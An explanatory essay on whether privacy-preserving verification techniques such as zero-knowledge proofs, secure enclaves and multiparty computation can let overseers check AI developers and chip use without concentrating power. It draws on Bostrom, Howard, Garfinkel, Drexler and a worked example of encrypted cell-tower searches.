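# Whether privacy-preserving verification dissolves the tradeoff between AI safety oversight and concentrated power

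## What AI safety oversight needs to know, and the power it gives

AI safety oversight means checking whether the people who build and run powerful artificial intelligence follow rules against serious harm. Governments, inspectors and outside auditors all do some of this work. The harms include AI help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and, at the extreme, systems that their makers can no longer control. A developer or state with something to hide will not volunteer it, so an overseer needs a way to inspect data centres, unreleased models and perhaps users' conversations with them, as well as the authority to make somebody stop.

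Such an overseer is dangerous too. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a "recursive oversight problem", in which appointing someone to watch over sensitive information creates another party who knows more than the rest and could misuse it. The worst outcome is a concentration of power, where a few people or bodies gain control that others can no longer check or remove. The public seems to have to choose between the risks of the technology and those of the overseer.

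Privacy-preserving verification is a proposed way to avoid the tradeoff between safety oversight and concentrated power. It means checking that a claim about hidden data or a hidden computation is true without seeing the data. Gloria Z (2026) calls the opposition between verifiability and privacy "perhaps a false dichotomy" in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (a TEE is a sealed-off part of a chip). Whether the dichotomy is false depends on what overseers want to know and what else they could do with that knowledge.

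### What an overseer may ask to know

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which is why many proposals start with where the chips are. The United States has restricted exports of the best ones to China since 2022, but smugglers have got round the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to show where their chips are. One method is to ping a chip from trusted servers and use its response time to limit how far away it can be. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff told one of the bill's sponsors the company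 could comply. In November senators were considering the bill for the annual defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a slate of stricter chip-export bills for the same package.

A government could also use a map of the chips to learn which university, company or foreign rival owns substantial computing power, and where to go to seize or sabotage it. The owner may not know who is tracking the chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some chip shipments.

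Overseers also need to know how much computation a training run used, since size is a rough proxy for risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier reruns a sample of the declared jobs, and the operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. This leaves little margin for error. Gloria Z considers a site with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, where the operator hides 1 per cent of the capacity. The hidden capacity performs 10^17 operations a second and would reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit in one draft treaty, in about 100 days.

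Closing such a small gap requires a lot of disclosure. Under the scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), companies would confidentially declare their training code, training and usage data, and model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. An inspector given the weights to check a declaration could pass them to a favoured company or an intelligence service.

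Overseers may also ask how a model scores on dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack. Scher and Thiergart note that for the result to count, the tester must have the right model, neither side may leak secrets to the other, and the test must measure what it is supposed to measure. They call the science of such tests immature. A tester who sees everything learns which model is worth stealing and for which abilities. A tester who has a grudge or a friend in the industry can also choose tests that keep a competitor off the market.

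Finally, overseers need to know how people use AI, because some dangers appear only in use. Scher and Thiergart regard monitoring every running copy of a model as critical to many policy goals. But people ask AI systems about their illnesses, marriages and politics, so records of use would reveal their private lives. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, lists precedents for such surveillance in countries that most people would call liberal democracies. By their account, oversight bodies could not inspect the raw data collected under British and French interception laws, and members of parliament learned of secret risk-scoring systems, including a Dutch model for welfare fraud, only after leaks. In these cases, formal supervisors existed but lacked the information they needed to oversee the surveillance.

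### Bostrom and Howard

The best-known argument for accepting much stronger oversight is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means, roughly, the death of 15 per cent of humanity or the loss of half the world's output for more than a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things nearly everyone abhors, no authority can reliably solve problems between states, and human motives vary so widely that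 a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds each of the milder remedies too weak as a general solution. Secrets get out, ingredients may be everywhere already, and threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die. That leaves preventive policing, which would let a state intercept anyone who begins to prepare mass destruction, and strong global governance, which would hold states themselves to agreements. He illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review suspicious cases. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Because nobody could build such a system in the days after a black ball appears, he considers building it early and keeping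 it on standby.

He does not say that the world should do this, and he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He warns that despots could use the system to put down revolts, and that a world government that adopted a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Even a standby system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", risky even if nobody intends to activate it. To lower the risk, he suggests "structured transparency", which would use cryptography to require several independent parties to consent before the system runs and to give each decision-maker only the information she needs. The suggestion takes up one paragraph, and a footnote warns that someone could subvert the project or copy it without the safeguards.

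In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen feared that humanity would escape destruction only by living under Big Brother. He asked whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance" that prevents catastrophes while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He also worried that technical fixes of every kind shift power to the people who build them.

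Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, takes the opposite position. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most advanced models, a supervisory authority to enforce them and possibly licences to develop such models. Howard argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that no one can guarantee it will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow, filtered service, while people inside the company still have the full model. If AI becomes as powerful as the regulators fear, he argues, those insiders gain an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the government, and anyone hungry for power will try to buy, steal or manoeuvre a way in. He warns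 that the licensing board, which decides who may build the technology, becomes "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

Howard argues that enforcement would make matters worse. People can train models together over the internet on ordinary gaming hardware, so an effective limit on training would require policing personal computers. He would regulate use instead, with liability for those who do harm, disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and open models so that defenders have the same tools as attackers.

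Howard wrote "We have time" and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1 per cent, but that forecast is hard to rely on in late 2026. His claim that nobody can enforce limits on computation is also stronger than the evidence supports. Scher and Thiergart agree that distributed training is a serious problem, but judge that many agreements could be verified with enough political will. Howard and Bostrom disagree more deeply about liability, which works only after the harm and only on people who fear punishment. Bostrom is concerned with harm that no court can repair and people whom no penalty deters. If AI puts that kind of harm within many people's reach, Howard's remedy comes too late. If it does not, Bostrom's remedy would do great harm for very little benefit. Neither man disputes that an authority able to see everything and compel obedience would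 itself be dangerous.

### Four powers, and the claim under test

"Oversight" covers four powers that need not belong to the same body: access to the information, writing the rules that define a violation, judging whether a given party has complied, and enforcing that judgment with a fine, a ban, a machine shutdown or an arrest.

Chip tracking has all four steps. The ping shows officials where a chip is. Congress would write only part of the rule, because the bill accepts several kinds of check, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department decides which one applies. Officials would have to judge whether a chip in the wrong place was smuggled or moved innocently, and they and the prosecutors would act on the answer. A perfectly private ping, confirming only that the chip was still in the permitted country, would change what officials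 see but not the other three steps.

Constitutions have long kept such powers apart. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) applies this idea to AI, noting that separation of powers and federalism divide authority deliberately to prevent tyranny. It also cites proposals for oversight bodies that audit, compel disclosure and impose sanctions, which would recombine seeing, judging and enforcing in one institution. The holder of any of the four powers can be captured, meaning that a verifier or rule-writer comes to serve the party it oversees, or a government, instead of the public. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared surveillance systems and found that oversight of centralised ones was prone to capture, since fewer institutions can veto what the operators do. Dispersing control did not solve the problem. Flock Safety, an American company whose number-plate cameras serve many separate police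 forces, businesses and neighbourhoods, cannot detect when a user abuses the system.

In privacy-preserving verification, a prover, the party that must show compliance, gives evidence to a verifier, which checks it against a specification. The specification is an exact statement, such as a computation threshold, a test set or a list of banned items. If the method works, the verifier learns whether the specification holds and little else, so the power to see shrinks. To dissolve the tradeoff, the method would have to make the other three powers stop being dangerous too: it would have to prevent rule-writers from quietly turning the specification to another purpose, let the people under judgment and the public check the verdict, and keep any single office from using the means of enforcement outside the agreed rules. An arrangement that only limited what the verifier sees might still be well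 worth having, but a smaller version of the tradeoff would remain.

### The basic tools

Seven tools recur in these proposals, usually in combination.

A cryptographic commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so that nobody can change it later. It works like a sealed envelope that a football fan gives to a friend with a guess at tomorrow's score inside, so that the friend can't read the guess before the match and the fan can't change it afterwards. Software makes the commitment with a hash function H, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The prover publishes c = H(m, r), where m is the data and r is a random number that keeps outsiders from finding m by trial and error. When the prover later reveals m and r, anyone can recompute c to check that the data is unchanged, because finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

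A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Bluemke and colleagues give the example of a barman who checks a driver's licence and sees the customer's name, address and date of birth. With a zero-knowledge proof, the customer could show that the licensing office confirms they are old enough to drink, and keep the rest private. The obstacle for AI is speed. Gloria Z reports that proving a particular model produced a particular answer slows the model down by several orders of magnitude.

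Secure multiparty computation lets several people calculate a joint result while each keeps their own figures hidden. Suppose three colleagues want to know their average salary. Each splits their salary into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each then announces only the sum of the three numbers they hold. The three sums add up to their total pay, which they divide by three to get the average. Two colleagues who share their salaries with each other can still subtract them from the total to find the third, and hiding the inputs can't prevent this because the leak comes from the result itself.

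A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a chip whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. It encrypts what it keeps in memory, but the operator can still see patterns in its activity. Researchers have repeatedly used such patterns, or physical access to the machine, to extract secrets.

Attestation is a signed report from a chip identifying the software it is running. The chip takes a hash of the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Someone who trusts the manufacturer can therefore rely on the report without trusting the chip's operator, but anyone who controlled the manufacturer's certifying keys could issue false reports. The report also doesn't show whether the software is any good, so somebody still has to read the code.

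A threshold key is split among several holders so that a set number of them must act together to use it. Similarly, a bank deposit box opens only when the customer and a clerk both turn their keys. The digital version can require, say, any two of five holders. In that case, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder has a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can use their points to find the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret.

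A transparency log is a public record that its keeper can add to, but nobody can remove entries without being noticed. People who keep copies of the log can compare them to find out whether the keeper has changed an old entry or given them different versions. Gloria Z notes that AI companies can record each software release in such a log, which makes it harder to secretly give a chosen user an altered version.

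## Structured transparency: the hope and what its authors concede

Cryptographers worked out the theory behind most of these tools in the 1970s and 1980s. The general case for using them to make surveillance less dangerous is newer, and a group of researchers at Oxford did much to develop it. They call their aim structured transparency, which means arranging each flow of information so that everyone involved learns only what agreed rules allow and can use it only as agreed. They also acknowledge that this would leave some problems unsolved.

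### The sniffer dog

In *Recent Developments in Cryptography and Potential Long-Term Consequences* (2017), Ben Garfinkel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described a way for a government to search people's data without collecting it. The idea came from Andrew Trask, a machine-learning researcher. An agency trains a classifier to estimate from a person's data whether they are committing a particular crime, and an independent body checks that it seldom flags innocent people. The agency encrypts the classifier's settings and sends it to the companies that hold the data, such as email providers. The companies run it on their users' data using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted answer. They send back the results, which only the agency can decrypt. The agency gets a list of suspects without seeing anyone's emails, and the companies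 don't learn who is on the list or what the classifier looks for.

Garfinkel made the broader argument in a 2018 talk in San Francisco, using the example of a bomb-sniffing dog. A police officer without a dog faces a tradeoff between privacy and security, because the officer can either open a bag and see everything in it or leave it shut and not learn whether it contains a bomb. With a dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks, and if the dog never makes a mistake, nobody with a harmless bag loses any privacy.

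Garfinkel also described a tradeoff between accountability and security. Governments often keep their search methods secret, arguing that people who know the methods can evade them, but the public can't tell whether a secret method is fair or whether officers follow it. The dog helps here too, because the bag's owner can see that the officer used a dog instead of rummaging, and the officer can't easily claim that the dog barked when it didn't.

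He expected software to take over much of surveillance, and thought this could bring the dog's advantages to other searches. Software can sift data so that people see only the suspicious cases, blur bystanders' faces in police video, and keep reliable logs. It also wouldn't spy on former lovers, which staff at the US National Security Agency did often enough, by Garfinkel's account, to have a word for it ("LoveInt"). An auditor can examine one program instead of thousands of officers and measure how often it is wrong, which is rarely possible with an officer's hunches. Secure multiparty computation could let police find a phone that was near several robberies without collecting everyone else's records. Zero-knowledge proofs could let an agency show that it follows an approved procedure without revealing the details.

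Garfinkel had a political reason for wanting all this. When the tradeoff is harsher, people who fear one danger fight harder to block remedies for the other. He thought most participants in the debate spent too much time arguing about how much privacy to give up for how much security, or denying that they had to give up any, and too little time looking for ways to make the tradeoff less severe.

He wrote in 2017 that the encrypted classifier needed both better AI and much more efficient cryptography. The first condition has since been met, as AI systems can now read private messages in bulk and judge what the writers are doing, but the same work under encryption still takes far more computation. A government can therefore run the automated searches today without the privacy protections. Even when the cryptography works, governments may not adopt it. Garfinkel told his audience in 2018 that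 he believed Estonia's government had used multiparty computation to find tax fraud without collecting companies' accounts. In the revised edition of his report, *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (2021), he wrote that Estonia had not adopted the system.

Garfinkel warned that accuracy would be especially difficult to achieve for rare crimes such as terrorism. Suppose a country of 50 million people contains 500 terrorists, and an agency's classifier catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 495 terrorists and about 50,000 innocent people, so roughly 99 in every 100 people whose private files the agency opens are innocent. For even half of them to be guilty, the agency would have to cut false alarms to about one person in 100,000.

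The dog analogy also makes the choice of target look simpler than it is. Garfinkel compares the classifier to a drug-sniffing dog in his report and a bomb-sniffing dog in his talk. Somebody chose what to train each dog to find, and a traveller who hears a bark can't tell what that was. In the encrypted scheme, the email company can't tell what the classifier is looking for either, because the agency hides the settings to stop criminals from dodging it. A classifier for terrorism and a classifier for political dissent could look the same to the company running them. The public has to rely on the auditing body to know which is in use, and Garfinkel listed the need to trust that body among the scheme's weaknesses.

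### Copying, bundling and watching the watchers

Trask, Bluemke, Garfinkel and colleagues (2020) turned these ideas into a general framework in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. They begin with a much older example, the secret ballot, which lets the public learn the totals without revealing how anyone voted. Most exchanges of information are harder to arrange, which they attribute to three problems.

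The copy problem is that anyone who receives information can do what they like with it, restrained only by law or public disapproval. The bundling problem is that useful facts come attached to others. Security footage that shows whether a suspect was on a street also shows everyone else who was there. Societies often deal with both problems by appointing a trusted overseer, which leads to the third, the recursive oversight problem of who watches the overseer. Bluemke and colleagues later added an edit problem, in which whoever holds the information changes it before passing it on, as a company might swap an audited model for a different one. Trask and colleagues treat copying as the central problem in the abstract of their 2024 revision, and say the other problems make it worse.

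The framework breaks a good flow of information into five components, which Bluemke and colleagues apply to outside scrutiny of AI models. Suppose a laboratory wants to test whether a company's unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company won't share the model's weights, and the laboratory won't share its test questions because the questions are themselves hazardous and the company could train the model to pass.

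*Input privacy* means that people can process information without seeing it. The company and the laboratory could put the model and the questions into a secure enclave, which would run the test without showing either side what the other had put in.

*Output privacy* means that whoever receives the result can't work backwards from it to the inputs. The laboratory might get a score instead of the model's full answers, because with enough full answers it could train a copy of the model.

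*Input verification* lets the recipient check where the information came from. If the company publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, the laboratory can confirm that it tested the same model the company later releases.

*Output verification* lets the recipient check the calculation. The laboratory would get evidence that the enclave used every question and scored the answers by the agreed method.

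*Flow governance* guarantees everyone with a stake in the information that others will use it only as intended. For example, the enclave could be set up to run a new test, or release the full answers, only if the company, the laboratory and a public body all approved with their own keys.

Not every use needs all five requirements. Trask and colleagues think designers could probably omit verification for household electricity meters, because nobody gains by falsifying the readings. An AI developer who could lose the right to sell a model has a great deal to gain from falsifying evidence, so safety oversight needs all five. Without modern cryptography, the requirements also conflict, since an auditor normally has to look at the books to check them.

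The 2020 paper is most hopeful about auditing. An auditor who can run an agreed test and learn only the result gains little power from doing the job. Small organisations could then check data that nobody would trust them to hold, which Trask and colleagues suggest could create new checks and balances and spread power more fairly. In AI, a university, a charity or a small country could check a claim that today only the developer or an intelligence agency could check. Besides protecting privacy, this would make oversight less concentrated, because a society could have many overseers without giving any of them much power.

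### Drexler's limits on questions

Eric Drexler, the engineer who proposed the name "structured transparency", applied the idea to domestic security in *Security without Dystopia* (2024). He sketches a system for detecting plans for hijackings, bombings and biological attacks while "reliably precluding mass surveillance". AI systems inside a sealed computing environment can access rich sources of data and follow any clue, but can report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators may ask a fixed number of questions, each about a particular case. Substantial evidence of a serious threat unlocks wider access, much as a subpoena does.

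Drexler describes further controls. Time windows would let investigators use current data while older records stay sealed. Sensitive steps could require approval from several people with separate keys, and overseers could withdraw access after an abuse. He points out that institutions already use such controls piecemeal. Census offices, for example, limit the number and kind of queries researchers can run on their data.

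For statistics, a query budget can have an exact meaning. Suppose officials want to know how many people asked an AI system about making a virus. With differential privacy, a technique that Trask and colleagues recommend for output privacy, the data-holder adds random noise to each answer so that no single person's data affects it much. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's records, and let M be the noisy calculation. Then for every set S of possible answers,

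P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, adding one person's records can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 10.5 per cent. Privacy loss adds up across answers, so after ten of them ε may reach 1, and the probability could then rise by a factor of about 2.7. Somebody therefore has to decide when the data-holder must stop answering.

Differential privacy can't pick out one plotter, because its purpose is to hide individuals. Drexler's investigators would instead need a plain limit on how many people they look up. That would stop a government from watching everyone, but it would do much less to protect the people an aspiring autocrat most wants to watch. In a country of 60 million, 1,000 searches a year would reach fewer than one person in 50,000, but they could cover most of the parliament, the senior judges and the editors of the main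 newspapers. These people would have to depend on the rule about which cases are permissible and on the officials who interpret it.

Drexler's design also handles data differently from Garfinkel's. Under Garfinkel's scheme, the companies keep the data and no agency ever holds it, while Drexler gives AI systems access to the raw data and limits what they release. A later government that removed those limits would have a working mass surveillance system, which is close to what Bostrom feared from a system on standby. Drexler acknowledges that complexity, reliability and trust become harder to manage as such systems grow, and suggests opening their design and operation to inspection so that people who distrust one another can check them. He doesn't settle who would set the budget, define a threat or hold the keys.

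### "Ideal for whom?"

Trask and colleagues leave such choices out on purpose. They distinguish the ends of an information flow, meaning who ought to learn what, from the means of enforcing it. Communities with different values will disagree about the ends, so the paper discusses them briefly and then deals only with the means. They call the tools "morally agnostic" and warn that one must always ask "ideal for whom?", because the people with the power to design a system may want something quite different from its users. In their example, a company analyses people's online activity under perfect encryption, satisfies both input and output privacy, and uses what it learns to manipulate those people.

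In his 2021 report, Garfinkel made the same concession about governments. He wrote that privacy-preserving surveillance helps enforce unjust laws as effectively as just ones, and that nobody should assume it would benefit society. Where homosexuality is a crime, the police may struggle to enforce the law without prying into people's homes and letters, so public dislike of prying protects gay people. A classifier that reported only offenders would remove that protection, making the state more dangerous even if the classifier worked perfectly.

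Trask and colleagues also warn in the 2020 paper that some of the tools could reduce accountability. They don't explain how, but one way is by removing potential whistleblowers. An analyst who reads files on political opponents knows that something is wrong and can tell a journalist. If an encrypted classifier replaces the analyst, fewer people can notice. Members of parliament learned about the secret risk-scoring systems in the previous section through leaks, and a system designed never to leak would prevent such disclosures as well as harmful ones. Trask and colleagues answer that no single technology will be enough and that laws and institutions must make up for what the technology lacks.

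Recent legal scholarship gives another reason for their caution. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) examines protocols that would give governments access to encrypted data without weakening everyone's security. Opponents of such access have mostly argued that any opening for the police would also let in criminals and spies. That argument would no longer hold if cryptographers solved the problem, but Monteiro finds that opponents' objections to Apple's abandoned photo-scanning system already went beyond security. He concludes that privacy must involve more than keeping intruders out, though he doesn't try to define what else it involves.

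### Who may change the rules

Flow governance comes closest of the five components to the power to write the rules. Trask and colleagues observe that even when the other four work, someone may still have the authority to modify the flow. They illustrate flow governance with a letter in a safe whose combination only the recipient knows. This is an odd example, because the recipient can open the safe alone and copy the letter. Their other example, a deposit box that needs several keys, is better. Multiparty computation does the same for data, and they note that it lets designers choose any parties to govern the flow together.

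Giving a judge a necessary share of the decryption key is a stronger safeguard than a written rule that forbids wider searches without her consent, because an official can ignore the rule but can't read the data without her share. But the designers still have to choose the key-holders, and someone must appoint their successors. A legislature might order all the key-holders to consent, or a government might replace the ones who refuse.

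In the 1990s, Monteiro recounts, the United States tried a split key with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but kept a way in for the government. The government split each chip's key between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a division of the Treasury. Both belonged to the executive branch, so the split put no independent check on the president, and it could do little to reassure anyone who distrusted both holders. Nobody ever found a flaw that exposed the encrypted calls, though a researcher found a way for users to defeat the government's access. The plan met strong opposition over privacy and harm to innovation, and American companies expected foreign customers to refuse a product that gave the US government access to their data.

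The cryptographer Rogaway (2015) wrote that "cryptography rearranges power". Splitting a key, for example, moves some of the power to look from the investigators to the key-holders and whoever appoints them. Software can also shift power. Bluemke and colleagues warn that if AI audits come to depend on one company's proprietary system, that company could effectively own the governance of AI, and they recommend open standards like those of the internet.

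Flow governance therefore gives people a way to enforce an agreement about who may change the rules, but constitutions, courts and elections have to settle who should be party to it. In a country where these institutions are weak, the government that wants the surveillance will probably choose the key-holders too.

### Moving the frontier

Despite its title, *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs* claims only that the tools could expand the Pareto frontier, the set of best available outcomes, where getting more of one good thing means giving up some of another. Officers who open bags at random must open half of them to expect to find half the bombs. If a dog barks at 95 per cent of bombs and 2 per cent of harmless bags, officers who open only the bags it barks at can expect to find 95 per cent of the bombs while opening one harmless bag in fifty. Security and privacy both improve a great deal, but a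 tradeoff remains, because a dog trained to bark more readily would catch more bombs and cause officers to open more harmless bags. Only a dog that made no mistakes would remove the tradeoff, and it would do so only for the question of whether a bag contains a bomb.

Even perfect cryptography can't answer some questions. Garfinkel noted in 2021 that proving a banned material exists nowhere in a country is much harder than proving that some object exists. Similarly, an AI company can prove things about the chips and training runs it declares, but those proofs can't rule out an undeclared data centre. To look for one, an inspector needs satellites, informants or the right to enter buildings.

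The frontier in these papers also measures the wrong thing for anyone worried about concentrated power. It compares how useful information is with how much privacy people lose or how easily someone could misuse the data, but not with how much an authority can do to people using the answers it is entitled to get. Suppose each police search exposes the records of 100 bystanders, and the public will tolerate 10,000 such exposures a year. The police can then make 100 searches a year. If better cryptography cuts the exposure to one bystander per search, they can make 10,000 and pursue a hundred times as many targets without any more loss of privacy for bystanders. Garfinkel wrote that if highly private surveillance becomes feasible, it is easy to imagine governments in many countries expanding their surveillance powers.

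A society could also use the technology to check the police, by letting courts, charities and opposition parties test how officers choose their targets without seeing the files. But the agency that pays for the system has much more reason to ask for searches than for these checks.

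## Searching cell-tower records without collecting them

In 2010 the FBI was looking for the High Country Bandits, its name for two masked men who robbed small rural banks in the American south-west. Phoenix New Times' *"High Country Bandits" Busted in Show Low* reported that police blamed them for 16 robberies in four states. Gizmodo recounts that the masks hid the men's faces from security cameras, but a witness had noticed a man talking on a mobile phone near one of the banks. The FBI therefore asked phone companies for "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a given tower during a given period, and looked for numbers that appeared repeatedly near the robberies.

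*Privacy in the Dumps* (Lux, 2020) reports that the FBI obtained four cell-tower dumps containing about 150,000 numbers, and that only two numbers matched, both belonging to the robbers. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, instead describe three dumps, one matching phone and about 149,999 innocent bystanders. The researchers could not find out whether the FBI kept the bystanders' numbers, investigated any of them or passed the lists to other agencies. Gizmodo notes that the FBI didn't need a warrant to get the records.

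The same three computer scientists, Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, had already proposed a way to find the robbers without collecting everyone else's records. *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (2014) used private set intersection, a form of multiparty computation that finds the entries common to several lists and keeps the rest hidden. They also wanted surveillance to follow an "openness principle". A government could keep the details of an investigation secret, but it would have to set out in public law any procedure that handled the data of people not under suspicion, so that citizens could read and challenge it.

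### Three lists of five phones

The protocol needs several government agencies, each with its own key. Segal and colleagues tested it with three, to match the three branches of government. Yale Alumni Magazine's *This just in* gives the example of a police agency, the judge who authorises the search and an oversight body in the legislature.

The search also needs two kinds of encryption. The first, ElGamal, protects the records in storage. It mixes a new random number into each entry, so the same phone looks different each time and nobody can match entries. The second, Pohlig-Hellman, always turns the same phone into the same code, so entries can be matched. The agencies can each add or remove their own layer of either kind in any order.

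The second kind is simple enough to do by hand. The agencies agree on a prime number p, and each picks a secret exponent. To encrypt a phone number m, an agency raises it to its exponent and keeps the remainder after dividing by p. If the three exponents are a, b and c, the final code is

m^(abc) mod p.

Suppose p is 23, the police choose 3, the judge chooses 5 and the legislators choose 7. (A real system would use a prime hundreds of digits long, so that nobody could work out the exponents.) Each robbery produces a list of five phones, whose numbers are very short to keep the example simple.

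| Robbery | Phones near the bank | Codes the agencies compare, in numerical order |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 2, 3, 6, 14, 19 |
| Second | 3, 7, 10, 13, 17 | 6, 11, 16, 17, 19 |
| Third | 5, 6, 7, 12, 18 | 8, 9, 12, 15, 19 |

The phone company already knows the numbers in the middle column. The agencies start with 15 ElGamal entries that all look unrelated, including the three for phone 7. The police remove their own ElGamal layer from every entry and add their Pohlig-Hellman layer. They still can't read anything, because the judge's and legislators' layers remain. The judge and then the legislators do the same with their own layers. Under the encryption, the police's step turns phone 7 into 21, because 7³ is 343, which leaves a remainder of 21. The judge's step turns 21 into 14, and the legislators' step turns 14 into 19.

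All three agencies can now see the right-hand column. Code 19 is on every list, so one phone was near all three banks. Code 6 is on two lists, so another phone was near two of them, but the agencies can't tell whose it was. If many more codes match than they expected, any one agency can delete its exponent, and nobody can decrypt the codes until all three agree on a narrower search. Otherwise they each remove their layer from code 19 and recover phone 7. They never learn the other 11 numbers.

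The original program took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 numbers on three computers. In 2016 Segal and colleagues cut this to 10.5 minutes, mainly by using better machines and processing many entries at once. Either speed would be enough for an investigation that lasts days. The encrypted classifiers in Garfinkel's scheme need far more computation because they analyze the content of people's messages, whereas this protocol only checks whether numbers are equal.

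Segal and colleagues then built a similar protocol for contact chaining, in which investigators start with a suspect's phone and look for people connected to it by a chain of calls. If everyone has 30 contacts, a chain of two calls reaches about 900 people and a chain of three about 27,000. The agencies receive the phone numbers in encrypted form and can compare them with other lists, such as tower dumps. The warrant sets the length of the chain. It also keeps the search from going through any phone with more than a set number of contacts, so that a suspect's call to a popular pizza shop doesn't bring in all the other customers. In a test on data from a Slovak social network, a search that returned 27,338 encrypted entries took under two minutes.

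### What the key-holders still decide

With the 2014 protocol, the FBI would have received one or two numbers instead of 150,000, and nobody could later have searched the rest for some other purpose. That solves the problem of bulk collection, provided the law also bars agencies from ordering bulk copies of the records. Phone companies can still read their own records, so an agency that could order a copy wouldn't need the other two keys.

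The protocol doesn't determine who should approve a search or on what grounds. American law hadn't settled this either when Lux wrote. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government conducts a search under the Fourth Amendment when it obtains seven days of a person's location history, but Lux notes that the Court declined to say whether the same applies to tower dumps. The protocol would also work for places where no crime occurred. If the agencies entered the times and places of three opposition party rallies instead of three robberies, they would get a list of the party's most committed supporters.

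An agency that objected could delete its exponent, but someone has to decide how many matches are too many. Critics argued that a compliant court could set the limit high enough to decrypt a whole tower dump. In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford accept that this reasonably describes current surveillance but deny that surveillance has to work this way.

A limit on each search also does little to stop an agency from combining the results of many searches. The agency could compare one rally with each of 50 others and assemble a membership list from the 50 small results. Because every agency takes part in every search, each can count the searches and refuse to continue, but the designers leave the rules for when to refuse to law and policy.

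Some matches will be phones that belong to innocent people. Suppose 2 million phones move around a region at random and each tower dump catches 50,000 of them, or one in 40. By chance, about 1,250 phones would appear in both of any two dumps, and about 31 would appear in all three. People don't move at random, and a delivery driver might pass all three banks on an ordinary working day. The FBI's search worked so well partly because the banks were remote and far apart. In a city, the same protocol could give the police dozens of innocent people's names and no way to tell which to suspect.

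Finally, the key-holders could collude. Three agencies that pooled their keys could decrypt every stored record. For their contact-chaining protocol, Segal and colleagues assume that the agencies don't all do this, and argue that if they did, the public would be back where it is today, with a government that doesn't meaningfully account for its surveillance. They also assume that everyone follows the protocol correctly. Zero-knowledge proofs might make the second assumption unnecessary, for example by stopping a rogue official from altering the data to incriminate someone.

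### A public entry or a high price

Later designs try to restrain officials who can't be trusted to restrain one another. *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) proposes a system called ARLEAS for end-to-end encrypted messages, which otherwise only the sender's and recipient's devices can read. A judge first signs a warrant. The police then have to post an entry on a public ledger, with a zero-knowledge proof that the judge signed the warrant and that it obeys preset limits, such as a maximum number of targets. The sender's app checks the ledger and encrypts each message once for the recipient and once in a form that the police can read only if an active warrant covers it. The sender can't tell whether a warrant covers the message.

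In *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*, Kaptchuk explains that the goal is for mathematics to enforce the rules, because the danger comes from people "who have no regard for the law". But a judge and police officers who collude can still approve an abusive warrant and read the messages. ARLEAS only ensures that doing so leaves a public entry, and whoever sets up the system decides how much that entry reveals. If the entry shows only that one more warrant is in force, a warrant against an opposition leader looks the same as one against a bank robber.

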